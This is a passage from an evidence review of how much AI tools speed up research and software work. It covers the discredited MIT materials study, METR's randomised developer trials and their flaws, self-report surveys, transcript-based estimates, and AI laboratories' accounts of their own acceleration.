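Before that, the paper had spread quickly. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and his fellow economist David Autor had praised it in the press. Toner-Rodgers presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2024, and testimony to the US Congress cited it the same month. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report from March 2025 in its entry on the case. MIT had begun its review by then.

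Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 with doubts about the study, according to Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. He could think of only two American materials companies with enough scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a valuable tool quiet. Both companies later told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or given Toner-Rodgers data. Dugan and Lahart also found that two earlier drafts, from April and September 2024, reported different figures. The number of research teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data came from a real company but that he had faked the agreement to use it.

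*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists warning signs in the paper that readers had missed. Nearly every result was clear and highly significant, although experiments on complicated work like research usually give mixed results. The paper also reduced the novelty of metals, polymers and other very different materials to a single score, which is extremely hard to do. The writer had seen the press coverage months earlier but hadn't opened the paper, because the claim that AI makes researchers more productive seemed unsurprising.

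People who already expect AI to speed up research have little reason to question a study that agrees with them. Random assignment made the paper more convincing, but the results are not evidence if the experiment never took place. By comparison, the experiment with 31,020 preprints found one extra revision per 200 papers, and the Mannheim trial found improvements on two of six measures. If a future trial of AI brainstorming reports large, clean gains at every stage, readers should ask who else has seen the raw data and whether the laboratory confirms that the trial happened.

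### Junior and senior researchers

The disowned paper also claimed that the best scientists gained most from AI because they could tell which suggestions were worth testing. This is plausible, but other trials give it little support. The Wang experiment suggests the opposite. It divided papers and authors by four characteristics, and each time the effect was statistically significant only in the less established group.

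| Less established group | Increase in revisions | p-value in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in an English-speaking country | 19.9% | 0.98 |
| Fewer references in the paper | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Lower h-index | 20.2% | 0.31 |
| Shorter career | 18.9% | 0.28 |

The h-index combines how many papers a researcher has written with how often others cite them. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where people have few others to ask for criticism. An established professor may already have had three colleagues read her draft.

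The experiment may have missed a small effect on established authors. Suppose they wrote half of the papers and, without AI help, would have revised as often as everyone else. Increases of 19% for junior authors and 12.5% overall would then imply an increase of about 6% for established authors. That is roughly 0.0024 more revisions per paper, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect.

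For brainstorming, seniority could matter in two opposing ways. A junior researcher has more to gain if the model's ideas are better than her own, while a senior one is probably better at picking the good ideas from a list. In the earlier calculation, choosing the best-rated of ten ideas gained 1.54 × *r* standard deviations over the average idea, where *r* is the correlation between her ratings and the ideas' true value. The benefit of using the model's list is then

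benefit = 1.54 × *r* + (value of the model's average idea − value of her own idea)

A junior researcher whose own idea is half a standard deviation worse than the model's average, and whose ratings have a correlation of 0.1, gains 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 standard deviations. A senior researcher whose own idea is half a standard deviation better than the model's average, and whose ratings have a correlation of 0.3, gets 0.46 − 0.5 = −0.04, so she might as well keep her own idea. If her correlation were 0.6, she would gain 0.42. Nobody has measured these quantities for researchers at different career stages, so it's unclear whether junior or senior researchers would benefit more.

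Mannheim's participants were all early in their careers, so the trial has no senior group for comparison. Chen's study had both undergraduates and graduate students, and reviewers ranked the undergraduates' proposals higher than the graduate students' on the same question. This gap may reflect differences in language background or in who joined the study. The rankings also compare how good the proposals were, not how much AI improved them.

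### Time to a result

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned senior scientists to receive AI help and measured how long they took to reach a new research result. The closest trials use tasks with known answers, junior participants, or times that participants recalled from memory.

The largest of these trials, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to ChatGPT. The teams tried to reproduce published social science results, find errors in the code and propose further checks. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results and teams with an AI assistant 91%, while AI-led teams reproduced only 37% and took longer.

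*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the teams without AI also found 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams (p = 0.017). This matters for brainstorming because a researcher with a long list of AI ideas needs to notice their flaws. However, the AI-assisted teams used older versions of ChatGPT, and reproducing a known result is a different task from finding a new one.

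*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which five of the paper's own authors reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an AI agent. Each attempt had a three-hour limit, which makes time harder to measure because someone who runs out of time might have needed another ten minutes or another week. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people in a biology laboratory, but they recruited novices to find out whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills.

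Only one of these studies timed the search for ideas separately. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues tested their own AI research software with seven doctoral-level AI researchers, comparing it with ordinary chatbots and with no AI. The software logged how long each stage took. For the other two conditions, participants recalled how long similar work from the past month had taken them. Times for the ideas stage were shorter with the software, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.125 for both).

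With seven participants, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Even if all seven had been faster with the software, the p-value would have been 2 / 2⁷, or about 0.016, and correcting for three comparisons would have raised it to 0.047. A single exception could have pushed it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Relying on participants' memories is a bigger problem, because a participant who liked the new software could easily remember her old way of working as slower than it was.

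In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered a longer randomised trial that will count the papers economists submit and publish over 24 months. That is long enough for some ideas to succeed or fail, although counting papers doesn't measure their quality. The participants will be doctoral students and economists within five years of their doctorate, so the trial will not show how AI affects senior researchers.

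## Speed trials with software developers

Programming is where anyone has come closest to timing experts at their own work with and without AI. METR ran two trials in which experienced developers worked on tasks from their own projects and were randomly assigned when they could use AI. In the first, METR also asked how much faster the developers thought AI had made them. Their answers can be checked against measured times, while a researcher's feeling of inspiration is hard to check.

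### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project was ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

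Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any that would take longer than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

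Because each developer did both kinds of task, differences in skill between people mattered less. The forecasts also let Becker and colleagues allow for the difficulty of each task. They fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 for tasks with AI allowed and 0 for the others. The change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. The adjustment mattered because the coin had sent slightly harder tasks to the AI condition. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a slowdown of 34%. After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

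The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated the cut at 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The expected speed uplift was therefore 1.32×, the perceived uplift 1.25× and the measured uplift 0.84×. Outside experts were even further off, with machine-learning experts predicting a 38% cut in time and economists 39%.

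The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI would change those times. One likely reason is that they never saw how long any task would have taken in the other condition.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or mixed evidence for nine. They warn against relying on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

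Two of the five factors concern the developers. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down. The other three factors concern the AI. It performed poorly on large, complicated projects, its output was unreliable, and it had no access to unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code had to stay for compatibility with older data.

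In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output, and 4% waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all the developers said they had to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand.

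Errors in the records don't seem to explain the result. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured from the recordings and 24% measured from the developers' own reports. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. Some work was still awaiting review when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate how long the final corrections would take. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about those times.

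### Objections to the trial

The trial covered 246 tasks but only 16 people, and the main analysis treats each task as a separate observation. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, the published interval understates the uncertainty about developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a near tripling, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. The range is this wide largely because of the borrowed assumption, but the reanalysis still gives good reason not to expect the same 19% slowdown in every trial.

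Recht (2025) objected in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the trial breaks SUTVA, a standard statistical assumption that the treatment of one unit doesn't affect the outcome of another. The units here were tasks, and each developer did many of them, in whatever order they liked and sometimes several at once. A developer might apply something learned from the AI to a later task where AI was forbidden. Or they might do the AI-free tasks first, while fresh. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers ordering their work this way, but they couldn't rule it out.

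Lack of practice is another possible explanation. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, pointed out that AI coding tools have a steep learning curve and that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. The evidence for this explanation is limited. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, but that could be due to skill with the tool, luck, or the developer having become slower without AI.

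Becker and colleagues largely accept the remaining objection, that the projects were unusual. Most programming doesn't take place in a million-line project that the programmer has known for five years. They say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One participant, using an unfamiliar tool for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

These objections give much more reason to doubt that AI slows down developers in general than to doubt the gap between felt and measured speed. Even at the favourable end of the interval, AI made tasks take 2% longer, while the developers believed it had cut the time by 20%.

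### Earlier trials that found gains

Before 2025, most trials had found that AI made programmers faster. The best-known figure, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), comes from GitHub researchers who timed 95 developers building a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished about 55% faster. Later field experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most.

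These results don't necessarily contradict METR's. A simple web server is a common exercise, and the models' training data probably included many versions of it. Novices also have more to gain than people who know a project very well. The field experiments used real work but counted finished pieces of code, and a developer can raise that count by splitting one change into three. METR's developers had defined their tasks before random assignment, so splitting wouldn't have helped.

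Even trials with similar measures have produced different results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some field experiments found no significant effect on the number of code changes accepted into a project, while another found a clear rise. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a single study typically used only five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer for every setting.

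### Why slow work can feel fast

Working with AI may feel quick because people mistake reduced effort for reduced time, as *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests. One participant in METR's trial said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, and another noticed no difference. But 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial ended, which would be a reasonable choice if the work was less tiring, even if it also took longer.

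*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar error in experiments with much simpler tasks. People predicted that a task would take them 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. They did not misjudge their unaided times in the same way. People who had used AI in an earlier phase of the experiment later used it more and believed more strongly that it saved time, so experience alone didn't correct the error. These were mostly predictions about tasks lasting a minute or two, whereas METR's developers were looking back on weeks of work.

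Developers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants in the web server experiment estimated their own gain at about 35%, well below the measured figure. Since developers underestimated their speed in one trial and overestimated it in another, no fixed adjustment will make their estimates accurate.

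### The late-2025 rerun

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 others joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
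|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup by itself. The change since the first trial is clearer. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%, with a rough 95% interval of 5% to 50% if the two estimates are treated as independent. But the comparison between the trials was not randomised. Six of the original developers were missing from the later trial, the tasks were different, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

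METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

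An example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 114 minutes each and the other four to 30 minutes each. The figures below compare the total time for the tasks she submits if she does them all with AI and if she does them all without it.

| Tasks submitted | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving |
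|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,200 | 804 | 33% |
| Two AI-friendly tasks withheld | 960 | 744 | 22.5% |
| All four AI-friendly tasks withheld | 720 | 684 | 5% |

If she withholds all four, the trial will show a saving of about 5%, no matter how many tasks like hers it includes. If a better model also cuts two of the remaining six tasks to 30 minutes, and she withholds those too, her true saving rises to 47%, but the trial still shows 5%. Such a trial can therefore completely miss an improvement in the tools.

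Developers who refuse to join the trial add to the problem. If three developers are like the one in the original example, and a fourth with the same amount of work would save 60% but refuses to join, the true average saving is about 40%. The trial still shows 5%.

The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants misjudged even the direction of the average effect. If developers misjudge which tasks those are, the tasks they withhold will resemble the ones they submit, and the bias will be small. METR still thinks it more likely that the measured figures understate the true speedup.

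The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Others let an AI agent run while they worked on something unrelated, which made it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and needs 10 minutes of attention, the task took 10 minutes if we count the developer's time, or 50 if we count elapsed time. Developers also said they attempted different tasks now that they had agents, which is why METR later asked about speed and value separately in its survey of technical workers.

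### Other designs and a newer trial

METR listed six lines of research that could replace or supplement the old design:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay
- records of how people use AI, from public code statistics to transcripts of their sessions
- questionnaires with carefully chosen questions, alongside studies of how people spend their time
- fixed tasks, the same for every participant
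- tests of AI agents working alone
- randomisation by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing

Randomising by person removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it makes developers more likely to refuse to take part, because they could face weeks without AI. It also requires more participants to detect the same effect. A fixed task prevents withholding too, but it loses the great strength of the first trial, in which developers did their own work.

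*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes, or further trains, an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

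The pilot had no group without AI, so nobody had to give it up, but this means the 1.8× figure measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total uplift from AI. The total uplift from Fable 5 would be 2.7× if people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as they would have without AI, and 1.8× if Opus 4.6 made no difference to them. The task also had a built-in score, the running time of the script, so METR could compare the groups at any point instead of waiting for everyone to finish.

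*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to estimate the total uplift without an AI-free group. Someone would estimate how long a task takes a person without AI, for instance 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then time a person doing it with AI. Any error in the estimate changes the reported uplift by the same factor. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours without AI, the true uplift is half the reported uplift.

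The slowdown of early 2025 does not describe current tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that newer models "cause material acceleration". That claim is firmer than the rerun's intervals support, though METR's conversations with participants also pointed to a speedup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are also improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. No one has yet measured how much faster experienced developers now work on their own projects.

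### From coding to brainstorming

The gap between felt and measured speed probably carries over to brainstorming, and may well be wider there. Talking to a chatbot takes less effort than starting from a blank page, so it could feel productive for the same reason that coding with AI felt fast. METR's developers misjudged their speed on tasks that took about two hours and ended in a visible result, whereas a researcher judging a brainstorming session has to estimate how many weeks it will save on a project she has barely begun.

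Trials with researchers are likely to have trouble finding people willing to work without AI, too. Researchers who talk through every problem with a model may refuse to give it up for a trial, and those who agree may hold back the problems on which they most want its help. The trial would then measure brainstorming on the problems where they expect it to help least.

Writing code faster doesn't always mean finishing more projects. In a non-randomised study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700 companies that adopted AI at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 20% to 30% more code, depending on the measure, but the companies did not complete significantly more tasks or projects. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Researchers face a similar limit when AI gives them fifty ideas and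 they have time to test only two.

In METR's first trial, a developer described each task in advance, and the task normally ended when another developer had reviewed the code and the project had accepted it. The same task could therefore be assigned to either condition. A brainstorming session has no such end point. If it leads a researcher to drop her original task for a better one, a trial that timed the original task could count that as a failure.

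Coding tasks are also short enough for a trial to include many of them. METR's first trial used 246, and its interval still ran from 2% to 39%. The same number of 400-hour research projects would take about 98,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for each of 16 researchers.

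## What researchers report, and what records of their work show

Because trials of whole research projects would take so long, most evidence about AI in everyday research comes from asking researchers or examining their transcripts, code and papers. Neither approach has a control group, so someone has to estimate what the researchers would have done without AI.

### A survey of technical workers

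Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people take on extra low-value tasks that AI makes quick.

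METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have delivered that month without AI. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The first two questions should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months would have delivered half as much in one. But the typical answers differed noticeably, so many respondents probably had no firm figure in mind. For someone who works five days a week, the range from 1.4 to 2 runs from two extra days of work a week to five.

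METR also checked each person's answers for contradictions and removed the 10 of the original 359 respondents who had too many. By far the most common problem was a division of working time that added up to 150% or more. The checks were lenient. Someone would have passed after answering "two months" to the first question, which implies a gain of 2×, and "70%" to the second, which implies about 1.4×. Someone who overestimated the value of AI by the same factor every time would also have passed.

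Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR looked at each of them in detail and could not confirm a gain that large for any of them. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have AI agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

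METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their speed, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

Respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report. The comparison would show whether their impressions are consistent over time, but not whether they are correct.

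The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who are enthusiastic about AI, or who have thought about it a lot, may have been more likely to respond.

The reported gains cover everything respondents used AI for, so they don't show how much came from brainstorming. METR asked how people divided their working time and how much they used AI for each activity, but it hasn't yet used those answers to check the reported gains. Answers about last month's work would also leave out most of the benefit of a better research idea, which might take a year to appear.

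### Scientists' estimates of their own speed

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to research. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini model to assess whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. The assistant drafted an outline and then a full report, and the scientists revised both. They spent 46.5 hours logged in to the tool and estimated that a comparable task would normally take 100 to 200 hours, or somewhat more.

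In a survey afterwards, every scientist reported that AI had at least doubled their speed. The last column of the table shows each scientist's logged time multiplied by the speedup that scientist reported.

| Reported speedup | Scientists | Implied hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3× | 7 | 93–140 |
| 4–6× | 1 | 186–279 |
| 7–10× | 1 | 326–465 |
| More than 10× | 4 | More than 465 |

The group's estimate of 100 to 200 hours implies a speedup of 2.1× to 4.3×. A speedup of more than 10× on the whole report would mean it normally takes more than 465 hours, so the four scientists who reported one may have been thinking of one part of the work, such as finding papers. The logged time leaves out work done outside the tool, such as proofreading. If each scientist had spent two hours on such work, the speedup would fall to between 1.4× and 2.8×.

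Buck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. The 13 scientists also co-wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff. Eight of the 13 said the assistant had lowered their mental burden, but people can mistake less effort for less time.

The outline is the part of this study most like brainstorming. Nearly all of the assistant's points stayed in the final version, and 37% of the final sentences were new material from the scientists. That could mean the first outline was good, or that the scientists fixated on it. Four scientists thought the AI's drafts had anchored their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral. A second group starting from a blank page would have helped settle this. But the scientists did assess the text critically, removing a claim of full scientific consensus that the currents are weakening and lowering the stated confidence that humans are the cause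 from medium to low.

Even so, the task was to weigh published evidence rather than find a new research project. The reported speedup combines searching, drafting and revising, and nobody estimated how much of it came from generating ideas.

### Creativity-support ratings

Developers of brainstorming tools often ask researchers how well a tool supported their creativity. One widely used questionnaire, the Creativity Support Index, includes questions about how easily people could explore different ideas, how much they enjoyed the activity and whether the results were worth the effort. Zhang and colleagues' survey of how people evaluate automated research describes such a study of Scideator, an interactive tool that helps researchers develop ideas from features of existing papers, such as their purpose and method. The 22 researchers who tried it gave it higher creativity-support ratings than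 a comparison tool.

Unlike METR's survey, this study separates brainstorming from coding and writing, but it measures how inspired users felt. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ratings describe the experience of using the tool and are not expert judgments of how novel the ideas were.

Such ratings are useful to a developer because researchers won't keep using a tool they find frustrating, but the ratings are poor evidence that the tool improves research. A tool that keeps offering suggestions could score well for exploration even if all of them were bad, just as the design faculty in Linsey's study thought a flawed example had helped them.

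### When to trust a self-report

Surveys are cheap, and they can cover hundreds of people in the time it takes to recruit for a trial. They are also more current, since according to METR most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later. Respondents can also describe work that no trial has studied, such as a year-long project that changed direction after a conversation with an AI model.

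The main objection to surveys is that most of them ask people to estimate something they never observed. Estimates of productivity gains have tended to be larger in surveys than in experiments, but AI improved in the years between them, so it's unclear how much of the difference is exaggeration. METR knows of only one study that collected both survey and experimental data from the same people on the same measure, its own early-2025 trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

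Researchers are probably better at reporting events than at estimating how much AI speeds them up. A researcher can say that she dropped a project on Tuesday after learning of a flaw from a model, or that the idea for her current experiment first appeared in a chatbot's reply. But she can't observe how long her work would have taken without AI. It's best if she records events the same day, before she forgets which ideas were hers.

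METR suggests asking managers too, since they may judge their employees' gains more objectively. But managers also lack the missing comparison, and one who has just bought AI tools for the team may want to believe the tools work.

Surveys can also ask what people would give up to keep using AI. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is limited evidence of the tools' value because the choice was hypothetical, METR used a language model to estimate salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR proposes making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

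### Transcripts and code

METR (2026) also tested whether records could replace people's estimates. Seven of its technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, a coding agent, from January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. For the time spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Then

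time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

If a person typed messages in six such periods and the model estimated that the work would take four hours unaided, the factor would be 4. The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, partly because the model's estimates were more often too high than too low, though typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. Staff also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time the changes would have taken without AI. Another reason is that nobody spends the whole day coding with an agent. Someone who does so for four hours at 4× and spends another four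 in meetings has an overall speedup of 2.5×.

When METR asked several of the staff how much faster AI had made them that day, all of them gave lower figures than the transcripts implied. Estimates based on records can therefore be higher than self-reports. A record shows what somebody produced, but the time the work would have taken without AI is still an estimate.

The method is also badly suited to brainstorming. The transcripts leave out ordinary chatbot conversations, and METR told the model to count abandoned work as zero, including any plan that a user asked for and then dropped for something else. This makes sense for code, since an abandoned feature is no use to anyone. But a researcher who spends an hour talking through a project with an AI and realises that it won't work may save 400 hours, and the method would count none of them.

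Epoch AI applied a similar method to public records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each accepted code change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch then added up the estimates by day for the project's 41 core contributors. The daily totals exceeded 24 hours on 0.7% of working days in the third quarter of 2025 and 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

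The estimate of 24 hours of work in a day suggests a large speedup, since no engineer could do that much alone, but it is imprecise. On a typical code change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had to infer from timestamps which days people had worked. The rise over time is stronger evidence than any one quarter's figure, though part of it could come from AI writing longer code for the same purpose. Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved. They also cover only accepted code, which doesn't show where the idea for a feature came from.

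### Publication records

Papers are a more direct measure of research output than code is. Buck and colleagues cite a January 2026 Nature paper by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans that links AI tools to greater impact for individual scientists but a narrower focus for science as a whole. This matters for brainstorming because a change that helps each researcher can still hurt the field, as with the ten researchers who ended up sharing four ideas.

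Studies that compare scientists who use AI with those who don't are subject to a selection effect. If the scientists who adopt AI were already writing three papers a year and the others two, adopters would publish 50% more even without any benefit from AI. Comparing the same scientists before and after they adopt AI removes that difference, but a scientist may start using AI in the same year she wins a grant or hires two students, which could also raise her output.

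Publication records also make it hard to distinguish AI's help with ideas from its help with writing. A paper that appears in 2026 may come from an idea its author had in 2024, so help with drafting will raise the paper count long before help with ideas can. AI could also increase the number of papers by making weak results easier to write up. The planned 24-month trial with economists will avoid the selection effect by assigning its AI tool at random, but a higher paper count in that trial could still come from help with either ideas or writing.

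### AI laboratories' accounts of their own pace

AI laboratories use their own models more heavily than almost anyone else and keep detailed internal records. They also have commercial reasons to slant their accounts of their progress, so outsiders need to check their claims.

Anthropic reported that its developers produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before it had coding agents. The company warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to the technology news site The Decoder. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real increase is somewhat smaller.

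It isn't clear what those employees were estimating. A blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests surveying employees who definitely understand the different meanings of uplift, ideally through a third party. METR (2026) had similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

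Kwa estimated the gain from the amount of code written. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code means √8, or 2.83, times as much research in his model. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research falls to roughly 2×. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

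The model assumes that AI helps only with code, so it leaves out brainstorming. It also estimates researchers' output rather than the laboratory's overall progress, which depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much and computing power stays the same, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

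METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining its pace directly and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that an index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

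Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, that these findings imply a 1.7× speedup due to AI. The figure comes from METR's assessment, so it isn't a second measurement. It is close to 1 plus 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Lorica (2026) gives the results of METR's alternative analyses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and applying the same calculation to them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis.

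| Analysis | Total acceleration | Part due to AI, assuming 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.1× | 1.08× |
| Including other laboratories' models | 1.4× | 1.32× |
| Main estimate | 1.9× | 1.72× |
| Highest estimate | 2.9× | 2.52× |

The 80% figure is a judgment that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

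Anthropic's public and private statements also differed in tone. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that in August the company publicly described a significant speedup that fell short of a doubling. In a confidential version of its report, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. The difference matters because a doubling is one of the conditions for a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she personally thinks the company has already crossed it.

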